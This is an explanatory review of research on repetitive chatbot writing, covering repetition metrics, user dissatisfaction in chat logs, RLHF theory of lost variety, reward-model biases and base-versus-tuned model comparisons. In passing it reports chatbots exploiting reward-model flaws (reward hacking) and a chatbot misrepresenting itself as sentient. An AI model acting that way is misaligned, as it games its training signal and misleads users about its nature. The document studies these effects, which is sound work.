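novelty = Σ Q(k) · log(Q(k) / P(k))

Q(k) is tactic k's share of the labels in the new reply, P(k) is its share in the previous reply, and the sum covers all ten tactics. Zhan and colleagues add 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero, and they cap the score at 5. Suppose the previous reply was three sentences of advice. With natural logarithms, another three sentences of advice would score 0, one sentence of advice and two questions would score about 1.3, and three questions would score about 2.6.

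The results below include two alternatives to MINT for comparison. One is a prompt that lists the tactics in earlier replies, with an instruction to prefer others. The other replaces the novelty score with a reward for using many tactics within a single reply. Empathy scores run from 1 to 5.

| Method | 1.7B: tactics per reply | Stickiness | Empathy | 4B: tactics per reply | Stickiness | Empathy |
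|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request for empathy | 4.5 | 0.51 | 3.60 | 4.7 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Prompt listing earlier tactics | 3.6 | 0.40 | 3.89 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 3.78 |
| Quality reward only | 6.4 | 0.65 | 4.42 | 6.6 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Quality and novelty (MINT) | 5.0 | 0.51 | 4.54 | 4.7 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Quality and many tactics | 8.6 | 0.86 | 3.56 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

Compared with the simple request, MINT reduced stickiness by 26.3% on the 4B model and left it unchanged on the 1.7B model. Empathy rose by an average of 25.3% across the two models. The judge was another language model, gpt-oss-120b, whose judgments matched those of human experts about as closely as the experts' judgments matched one another.

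Most of the rise in empathy came from the quality reward, which alone raised it by an average of 23%. Adding the novelty score mainly reduced unsolicited advice. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5, the 4B model scored 1.73 for such advice with the quality reward alone and 1.11 with MINT.

Stickiness depends heavily on how many tactics a reply contains. A reply that uses five of the ten tactics, picked at random, will repeat any given tactic from the previous reply half the time. In nine of the ten results above, stickiness is within 0.07 of the value expected from random choice. The quality reward raised stickiness, but it also led the models to put more tactics into each reply, which would have raised stickiness anyway. MINT's result on the 4B model is more convincing because stickiness fell while the number of tactics stayed the same.

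The prompt lowered stickiness at least as much as MINT on both models, with no training. MINT had the highest empathy scores, but the abstract's claim that it also surpassed every alternative on stickiness is wrong. Like the larger Claude models that stopped writing "not X but Y" when instructed to, the Qwen models could already vary their tactics but didn't do so by default.

Zhan and colleagues gave the models the 50 conversations from Lend an Ear and generated one new reply at each point, always with a person's earlier replies in the history instead of the model's own. The stickiness figures in the table therefore measure how often a model repeated a tactic that a person had just used. The researchers chose this design because a live test would have required distressed people to confide in an experimental chatbot. The tests don't show whether the improvement would last when a model builds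 on its own replies. The reward also compares each reply only with the one before it, so a model could receive it by alternating between advice and questions indefinitely.

The 4B model still used stock phrases after MINT training made its tactics more varied. In all three examples that Zhan and colleagues give, the trained model's reply opens with "It sounds like you're".

### Measures that rise as the history grows

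*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of repeated wording across a whole conversation. Cross-turn 4-gram repetition is the share of distinct four-word sequences in the current turn that appeared in any earlier turn. The sentence reuse rate is the share of sentences that closely resemble one from any earlier turn, meaning that the cosine similarity between their embeddings is above 0.8. This second measure can detect a recommendation repeated in slightly different words, which a count of four-word sequences may miss.

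Both measures tend to rise during a conversation even if the writer's habits stay the same, because later replies have more earlier replies to match. If a sentence has a 3% chance of matching something in any one earlier reply, a sentence in the tenth reply has about a 24% chance of matching something in at least one of the previous nine. A chart of either measure will therefore slope upward for almost any writer, so the slope alone doesn't show that a chatbot is getting worse.

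Herbster and colleagues deal with this by plotting an unmodified model next to each modified one and comparing them at the same point in the conversation. Tactic stickiness avoids the problem by comparing each reply only with the one before, so it would miss a chatbot that mentions heavy curtains in every third reply.

### When little remains to be said

A reply may also repeat earlier information because the chatbot has already given most of what the user needs. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured repeated information in a benchmark rather than in logs of real users. They started with 398 requests that sound harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how people impersonate celebrities on social media. Gemini 3 Flash played the user in 5,970 conversations with 14 models. It explained the innocent purpose in some conversations,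 and in the others it only objected, rephrased the request or made remarks such as "I see".

For each request, the researchers had a checklist of about 18 pieces of useful information. They measured redundancy as the share of checklist items in a reply that earlier replies had already covered. It rose in both kinds of conversation, but more steeply when the user had explained the purpose. A twelve-turn conversation has six messages from each side.

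| Conversations | Redundancy at turn 4 | Redundancy at turn 12 | Checklist covered by the sixth reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User explains the purpose | 36.2% | 77.4% | 66.4% |
| User does not explain it | 44.2% | 59.2% | 38.8% |

The 77.4% is easier to excuse than the 59.2%, even though it is higher. When the user had explained the purpose, the models had covered about two-thirds of the checklist by the end, so even a reply that drew on the checklist at random would have been mostly redundant by then. Without an explanation, most of what the models offered had already been covered, although more than 60% of the checklist had not, which is closer to the repetition that users complain about.

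Even then, some of the repetition may have been justified. A chatbot may withhold the remaining information because the request seems to have a harmful purpose. If a user asks the same question again in different words, the same answer may be correct. Real users also repeat themselves. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses as its reference, a third of users' messages contained only information that they had already given.

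A model can have a low redundancy rate because its first reply covers little and leaves more to add later, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest redundancy of the 14 models, but its first reply covered only 10.5% of the checklist. GPT-5-mini covered 37.6% in its first reply and later had one of the highest redundancy rates.

Anyone who treats repetition as a fault therefore needs a rule for exceptions. *DIAL* (2025), which lists ways a mental health support chatbot can fail, includes nearly identical questions and statements only if they have no clear or therapeutic reason. It counts a conversation that goes in circles as a failure only if the user shows frustration. This rule avoids penalizing useful repetition, but it will miss users who are bored and say nothing.

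### Complaints, restarts and departures

Logs of ordinary chatbot use contain many signs of dissatisfaction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats in which people compared models. They counted a message as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing. More than half of the labeled messages contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare.

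This doesn't mean that the replies were getting worse, because people who have what they need stop writing, and later messages come mostly from users with unsolved problems or further requests. The definition of negative feedback is also broad enough to include a polite request to label a chart axis. Still, the complaints often achieved little. When Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare the replies before and after negative feedback in LMSYS, taking the feedback into account, it rated the new reply higher in only 58% of cases.

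In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how users and chatbots establish that they understand each other. They used GPT-4o mini to label messages from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages and reworded an earlier request in 5%. In another dataset, where a person played the assistant, the figures were 3% and 4%, although those conversations involved different tasks.

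The chatbots rarely tried to prevent misunderstandings. They asked for clarification in 2% of replies and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. Some users gave up and started a new conversation. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous 30 minutes. Anyone analyzing each conversation separately would count these restarts as new requests and miss the failures that preceded them.

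A failure was also more likely after an earlier one. In WildChat, the probability that a user's message corrected or reworded something was 0.12 at the start of the conversation and 0.30 after a message that had already done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but the figures, like those for tactic stickiness, don't show that one failure causes the next, because harder or vaguer requests can produce several in a row anyway. They themselves argue that a request such as "write me a resume" will lead to trouble whatever the chatbot replies. Huang and colleagues removed the model's earlier replies from WildChat conversations to find out whether those replies were responsible.

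Frustration can also end a conversation. In undergraduates' ChatGPT logs, messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that a student would soon stop, according to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026). But many dissatisfied users leave no such message. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users rated 194 conversations and added notes about what happened. The 45 conversations with a failure averaged a rating of 3.02, compared with 4.54 for the rest. Most of the failures were recognizable only from the transcript and the user's note together.

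A long conversation also does not mean that the user is well served. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot had misrepresented itself as sentient. A developer who judged replies by conversation length would count both kinds of message as successes.

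## Theory of how rewards for single replies reduce variety

Researchers can use logs to measure how often a chatbot repeats itself, but not to determine whether its training encouraged the habit. For RLHF, a short formula describes the best-scoring chatbot and shows how a slight preference among raters could become a strong habit.

### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, express RLHF's balance between high scores and staying close to an earlier version of the model as a quantity that training tries to maximize. For a single prompt, it is:

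E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | A complete reply to the prompt |
| π(y) | The probability that the chatbot in training gives reply y |
| π_ref(y) | The probability that the reference model gives it, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning |
| r(y) | The reward model's score for the reply |
| E | The average over replies that the chatbot generates |
| β | A positive number that sets the strength of the penalty |
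| KL | The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability |

The divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the chatbot's replies, so the whole objective is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), and substituting this gives:

−β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)))]

The values of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, fixes that:

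π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so π* is the chatbot that maximizes the objective. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to add up to 1.

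Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If two replies have the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If all replies to a prompt had the same reward, the optimum would be the reference model itself. The optimum of RLHF therefore has less variety than the reference model only when rewards differ.

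Without the penalty, the chatbot would earn the most reward by giving only top-scoring replies. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse" and treats it as a flaw in using reward alone. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is partly meant to keep replies diverse.

### Whether the objective itself reduces variety

How well the penalty does this depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives two replies the same probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At the optimum, the higher-scoring reply is more probable by the following factor.

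| β | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | more than 10^43 |

These factors also depend on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common setting for β. They argue that with such a weak penalty, maximizing the objective reduces variety, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power.

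*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that if the reference model gives every reply some probability, so does the optimum. This is compatible with the earlier results, which follow from the same formula, because a reply can still be possible at a probability of one in 10^43, which is too low for any user ever to see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument about equal rewards is weaker. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, every correct answer usually earns the same reward. If the reference model is 99 times as likely to give one correct answer as another, the optimum keeps that ratio at any β. They count this as a collapse because they call a distribution diverse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. But the reference model was just as lopsided before reinforcement learning began, so the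 objective failed to add variety but didn't remove any.

Their own experiment also shows that training can depart from the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, mostly 1, which the model was already more likely to give before training. The formula would preserve the starting ratio, so it can't explain a run that ended on 2. Such runs possibly occur because training reinforces only the answers it samples, so an answer that comes up more often early on can become even more likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

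The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, in which GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model and two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of reply fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other, changes well within the margin of error. Replies became somewhat more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. An optimum with little variety therefore does not reliably predict how much variety a particular training run will remove.

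Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum, because a model that learned perfectly from it would reproduce the variety of its examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to surveys. At first, three of them gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate.

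### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewards can reduce variety even among equally good replies, because raters prefer familiar wording and so reward some of those replies more than others. The paper calls this preference typicality bias and bases the idea on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be truer and better.

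Zhang and colleagues model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the reply's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. The paper uses the reference model's log-probability to represent familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives common wording a high probability. Its version also has a noise term, but this is the same for every reply to a prompt and cancels out.

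Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum produces the factor exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)), which is π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains π_ref(y) once, so the result is:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. The last factor is the same for equally good replies, so it cancels. Their optimal probabilities are the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled.

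Suppose a chatbot can open its reply in three equally good ways. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the power is 3.

| Opening | Reference probability | Cubed | Divided by the sum, 0.160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| "That sounds exhausting." | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.17 |
| Straight to the advice | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.05 |

The chance that two users get the same opening rises from 38% to 64%, although no opening is better than another. The effect is like lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole replies and is built into the weights. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would also reproduce the raters' bias more accurately.

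Setting α equal to −β would remedy the loss of variety in this formula, because the power would be zero and all three openings would have a probability of one third. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, MARA, evens out the probabilities of replies that score above a threshold by giving the less probable ones a compensating bonus. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA ended near an even split. In the WildChat test, MARA produced an average of 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of reply, depending on the form of the penalty.

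### Testing for the bias in preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured typicality as a reply's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

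The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far too large to be due to chance. At the lower estimate, a reply one standard deviation more typical than the reply it is compared with would win about 59% of the time.

In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. These datasets are weaker evidence about human taste because they had no separate correctness ratings for the comparison, and in one of them GPT-4 supplied the preferences.

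Even in HelpSteer, equally correct responses can differ in quality. Clumsy or rambling prose is less probable and less helpful, so part of the estimated bias may be a justified preference for clear writing. A stricter test would use pairs that differ only in how familiar their wording is.

The estimates also don't fit directly into the formula. They use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply, which almost always falls as a reply gets longer. Taken literally, the formula therefore predicts a bias towards short replies, yet raters and reward models tend to favor long ones. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.001, the power would be 571, and a chatbot would give practically the same reply every time, but actual chatbots vary more than that.

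Zhang and colleagues also assume that the same model defines typicality and serves as the reference for the penalty. In practice, a base model would define typicality, and the reference would usually be a model after supervised fine-tuning. With two different models, the optimum would still favour familiar wording, but it would no longer be a simple power of the reference probabilities. The theory gives a plausible direction for the effect of RLHF but a poor estimate of its size.

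### Asking for several replies with probabilities

Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. The prompt asks for five replies and a probability for each, instead of a single reply. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one stereotyped joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a whole distribution of jokes is a varied set.

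In the paper's examples, a model asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," continued each time with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

In creative writing, the method produced replies that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from ordinary prompting. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

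| Text | One per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once, which lets the model avoid repeating jokes it has already written. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. The method also uses more tokens per request, and smaller models sometimes wrote worse texts with it.

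The prompt's success shows that the models can still produce varied replies. It is only weak evidence for typicality bias, because the prompt could also work if the models had stopped varying their replies for some other reason.

### Other biases in reward models

A reward model can also favor features that have little to do with familiarity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for five: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one exaggerating the feature. Four reward models scored the versions, and three people compared each pair.

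The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Overall, their choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. The exaggerated features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked.

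The training data may be part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the labeled pairs used to train the reward models. When only one reply contained a list, that reply was labeled as better 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

Suppose 20% of the reference model's replies contain a list and the reward model leans toward lists, giving them a bonus of 0.5. With β = 0.25 and everything else equal, the formula for the optimum implies that 65% of the optimal chatbot's replies contain a list. A bonus for a particular feature can make the less probable of two equally good replies the more probable one, which typicality bias alone cannot do. Such a bonus is therefore a better candidate explanation than typicality bias for habits that chatbots have and most people don't.

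Correcting these biases is difficult. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the reply that exaggerated a bias was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose slightly for lists and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias can redirect training towards another, for example from length to flattery or a confident tone. People also sometimes want a longer reply, and in earlier work that the paper cites, the reward model failed more than twice as often on such prompts after developers balanced the training data for length.

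Developers who replace human raters with AI models may introduce stronger biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges, the models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Training might also make a model's writing more predictable and, when that model is used as a judge, lead it to reward predictable writing, which would reinforce the effect.

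Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found little sign of this in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. Training made the models' stories more predictable, but no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable of two stories rose by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten prompts, so it can't rule out a rise of up to about five points on the most unequal pairs. The trained judges also made cruder errors. When asked which text was more creative, one chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the original story 87% of the time.

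### Rewards that ignore earlier replies

Within a single conversation, the effect of rewarding a phrase depends on what text the reward model is given. If it is given only the user's latest message and the new reply, an opening that raises the score of the first reply raises the score of the tenth by the same amount, and the reward doesn't penalize using it every time.

With the three openings above, the chance that five replies in a row begin with "Great question!" rises from 3% to 29%. These figures are inferred from the formula, not observed in real chatbots, and assume that the same three openings suit every message.

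The inference also doesn't explain why the models in Zhan and colleagues' logs were more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it. A reward for single replies makes a phrase frequent, but it doesn't make the chatbot more likely to use the phrase again right after using it.

A reward model can still take the conversation history into account. According to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), the simplest way to apply RLHF to dialogue is to train on the last reply with the earlier messages as context. Raters can then give a lower score to the fifth "Great question!" in a row, and a reward model can learn to do the same.

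But the conversation history in training usually comes from a dataset, so it doesn't contain the chatbot's own earlier replies. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot trained this way often began its replies with "Okay". Its earlier "Okay"s would not appear in the history, so the reward model had no repetition to penalize.

The researchers then trained the chatbot in whole conversations with a simulated user, and the reward model received the chatbot's earlier replies as input. The chatbot still learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, partly in the same ways as before, such as by asking several questions at once. A reward model that receives the real conversation history can penalize repetition, but only if it has learned to.

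Some developers therefore penalize repetition directly. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes separate scores for format, length and difference from the character's earlier replies. The reward is the lowest of the three, so a well-formatted reply of the right length still gets a low reward if it repeats an earlier one.

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes two simulated colleagues planning a team activity. With a reward for not repeating themselves, they settled the agenda within 12 turns. When the researchers removed that reward, the pair exchanged the same two messages of thanks from turn 14 to turn 19. In this one published example, the remaining rewards were not enough to prevent the loop.

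## Models compared before and after training

To find out where a habit came from, researchers give the same prompts to copies of a model saved before and after a training stage. Boggia mainly suspects RLHF of causing the "not X but Y" construction, but also points to copywriting and motivational posts in web text. If web text is responsible, a base model should already overuse the construction, whereas if RLHF is responsible, the construction should become more common between the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning and the finished chatbot.

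It is difficult to compare a base model fairly with an instruction-tuned one because a base model continues a question instead of answering it, and may treat it as part of a quiz, a story or a forum argument. Some of the variety in its output therefore comes from differences in the kind of document it produces. Adding a chat format makes the task clearer but puts the base model at a disadvantage, since its training data contains few documents in that format.

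Sampling settings can distort the result too, even when they are identical for both models. A temperature that gives readable text from a chatbot may give rambling or looping text from a base model, and nonsense counts as variety on most measures. Finally, a developer's "base" and "instruct" versions are usually several training stages apart, so a difference between them can't be attributed to any one stage.

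### A mistaken attribution to RLHF

An early and influential comparison got this last point wrong. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus repeatedly asked "Are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer. It often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. The base model's continuations varied much more.

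A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon turned into nonsense. Editing a reply partway through often failed to change its ending. In one test, janus inserted a remark about people who mistake shadows for substance. The model continued smoothly from the remark, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, about leaving the matter to each individual.

The bare question could begin many kinds of document, but another of janus's prompts was a short dialogue in which one speaker asks for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the other begins to answer. The base model, davinci, spread its probabilities fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's most likely number had a probability of anywhere from about 10% to 70%.

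The ranking reversed when the prompt imitated a Python programming session, with text-davinci-002 spreading its probabilities more evenly than davinci. A researcher who tried only one of these formats could have concluded either that training evened out the probabilities or that it concentrated them, depending on the format.

The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Then several sources told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. According to janus's correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. The method was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model replies that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the model's behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months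 without anyone objecting.

The correction rules out RLHF as the cause in this model, but human preferences could still have played a part. Labelers decided which replies were good enough to imitate, so if they gave top marks more readily to familiar or cautious wording, the model would have learned to favor that wording without a reward model.

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found that text-davinci-002 had lost more variety than an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In some cases, RLHF models had higher entropy than base models, meaning they spread their probabilities more evenly. The post describes its experiments as early, but they show that a loss of variety in a finished chatbot is not by itself a sign of RLHF.

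### Variety after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF

Researchers who train the models themselves know what happened at each stage. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with RLHF.

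They then measured variety in two ways, always at a temperature of 1. For variety within a prompt, they collected 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and compared the summaries of the same post. For variety across prompts, they took one summary of each post and compared those summaries with each other.

| Measure of variety | RLHF compared with supervised model: same post | Different posts |
|---|---|---|
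| Distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Average difference in meaning, from embeddings | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Contradictions between summaries, as opposed to agreement | No meaningful difference | No meaningful difference |

Most users would rarely notice the large loss, because few people ask for 16 summaries of the same text. Someone who complains that every reply sounds alike is comparing replies to different prompts, where the loss was small.

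Kirk and colleagues also tested whether the reward model alone could explain the loss of variety across posts. They had the supervised model write 16 drafts and the reward model pick the best one, with no further training. On the first two measures, the chosen summaries varied across posts about as much as the supervised model's, or more. GPT-4 also rated them more highly than the RLHF model's summaries. The same reward model could improve summaries without making them more alike, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself contributed to the loss. The test did not cover the much larger loss of variety among summaries of the same post.

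When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty for moving away from the supervised model, summaries of the same post became less varied and their quality fell. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum of RLHF, under which a stronger penalty should preserve more of the supervised model's variety. Either training stopped short of the optimum or it was unstable in some way that the formula leaves out. In either case, developers can't count on a stronger penalty to restore variety.

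Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful differences in variety in initial experiments on general instruction following, a task closer to ordinary chatbot use. They suspect that their measures were the problem, because these suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer replies. Another possible reason is that the supervised model had learned from the replies of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The "before" model was therefore already imitating one that had been through preference training, so there may have been little difference left to find.

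The summary results held for a second family of models, OPT, at several sizes. The comparison starts with the supervised model, so it doesn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step in a controlled series of models. It distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished replies, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently. Two researchers who measured different kinds of variety could therefore blame different stages and both be correct.

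More recent results don't suggest that RLHF reduces variety by a fixed amount either. Variety barely changed in GX-Chen and colleagues' WildChat test, which used a newer model, different prompts and a different measure than the summary experiment. Any of these differences could explain the smaller loss.

Comparisons like these are also becoming harder with current models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes many rounds of training, each using new model-written replies scored by a reward model or another language model. Developers also add worked-out reasoning to the training text before the chatbot stages, and Lambert doubts that a "true base model" still exists, even inside the companies. A researcher who uses the earliest released copy as the "before" condition may be testing a model that has already learned from chatbots.

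### Grammar and word choice in base and tuned models

Variety is separate from style, since a model could produce 16 very different replies and still overuse the same grammatical constructions in all of them. Reinhart and colleagues examined style in *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), using longer passages and a prompt that suits base models. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, read 500 words of a human text and wrote the next 500. Those first 500 words set the genre and tone for every model, which removes much of the problem with bare questions.

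The researchers counted 66 grammatical, lexical and rhetorical features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people, as in "The company expanded, creating new jobs." They used nominalizations, such as "the implementation of the plan" for "they implemented the plan", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. Using only the 66 features, a program could identify whether a person or one of six models had written a passage, and which model, 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

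The instruction-tuned models differed from people more than the base models did. This is compatible with OLMo learning grammatical templates early, since later training can make a construction from pretraining much more common. The comparison doesn't show which part of the later training had this effect.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to narrow this down for individual words. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and cut each in half. They had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct continue the first halves, and each model produced more than two million words. The rates below are per million words.

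| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The paper reports that use of "nuanced" rose by more than 8,300%, but the base model's rate of 0.6 per million means that it used the word only once or twice. "Underscore" is a more reliable example, because the base model used it about ten times and the Instruct model about 275 times. "Radar" is an accident of the sample, because several abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model stayed on the subject when the base model didn't.

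Juzek and Ward also compared the continuations with the real second halves. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in its text than in the human text. Training is therefore unlikely to have merely corrected for words that the base model used too rarely. Earlier studies had identified 32 words as typical of chatbots, and the Instruct model used 28 of them more often than the base model did.

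For these words, most of the overuse came after pretraining. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but the Instruct model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, safety training and training to use software tools. They argue that none of these other steps is known to cause overuse, which is a weak reason to exclude supervised fine-tuning, since example replies from another chatbot could contain the same words. Meta also used direct preference optimization for Llama 3, so the result isn't about RLHF in the narrow sense.

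### Whether raters prefer the overused words

If preference training is responsible, people who compare replies should tend to choose those with more of the overused words. Juzek and Ward tested this with 30 pairs of abstracts. They had Llama Instruct write hundreds of versions from the same keywords and discarded any that contained one of the 21 best-known chatbot words, such as "realm". They scored the rest by how many words from their list each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more steeply. Each pair had a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of similar length.

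AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries including Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

A preference this slight could still have a large effect. Reward models usually treat the log-odds of a preference as the difference in reward, which is about 0.1 here. If β is small, that difference would make the preferred abstract far more probable at the optimum of the objective that RLHF and direct preference optimization share.

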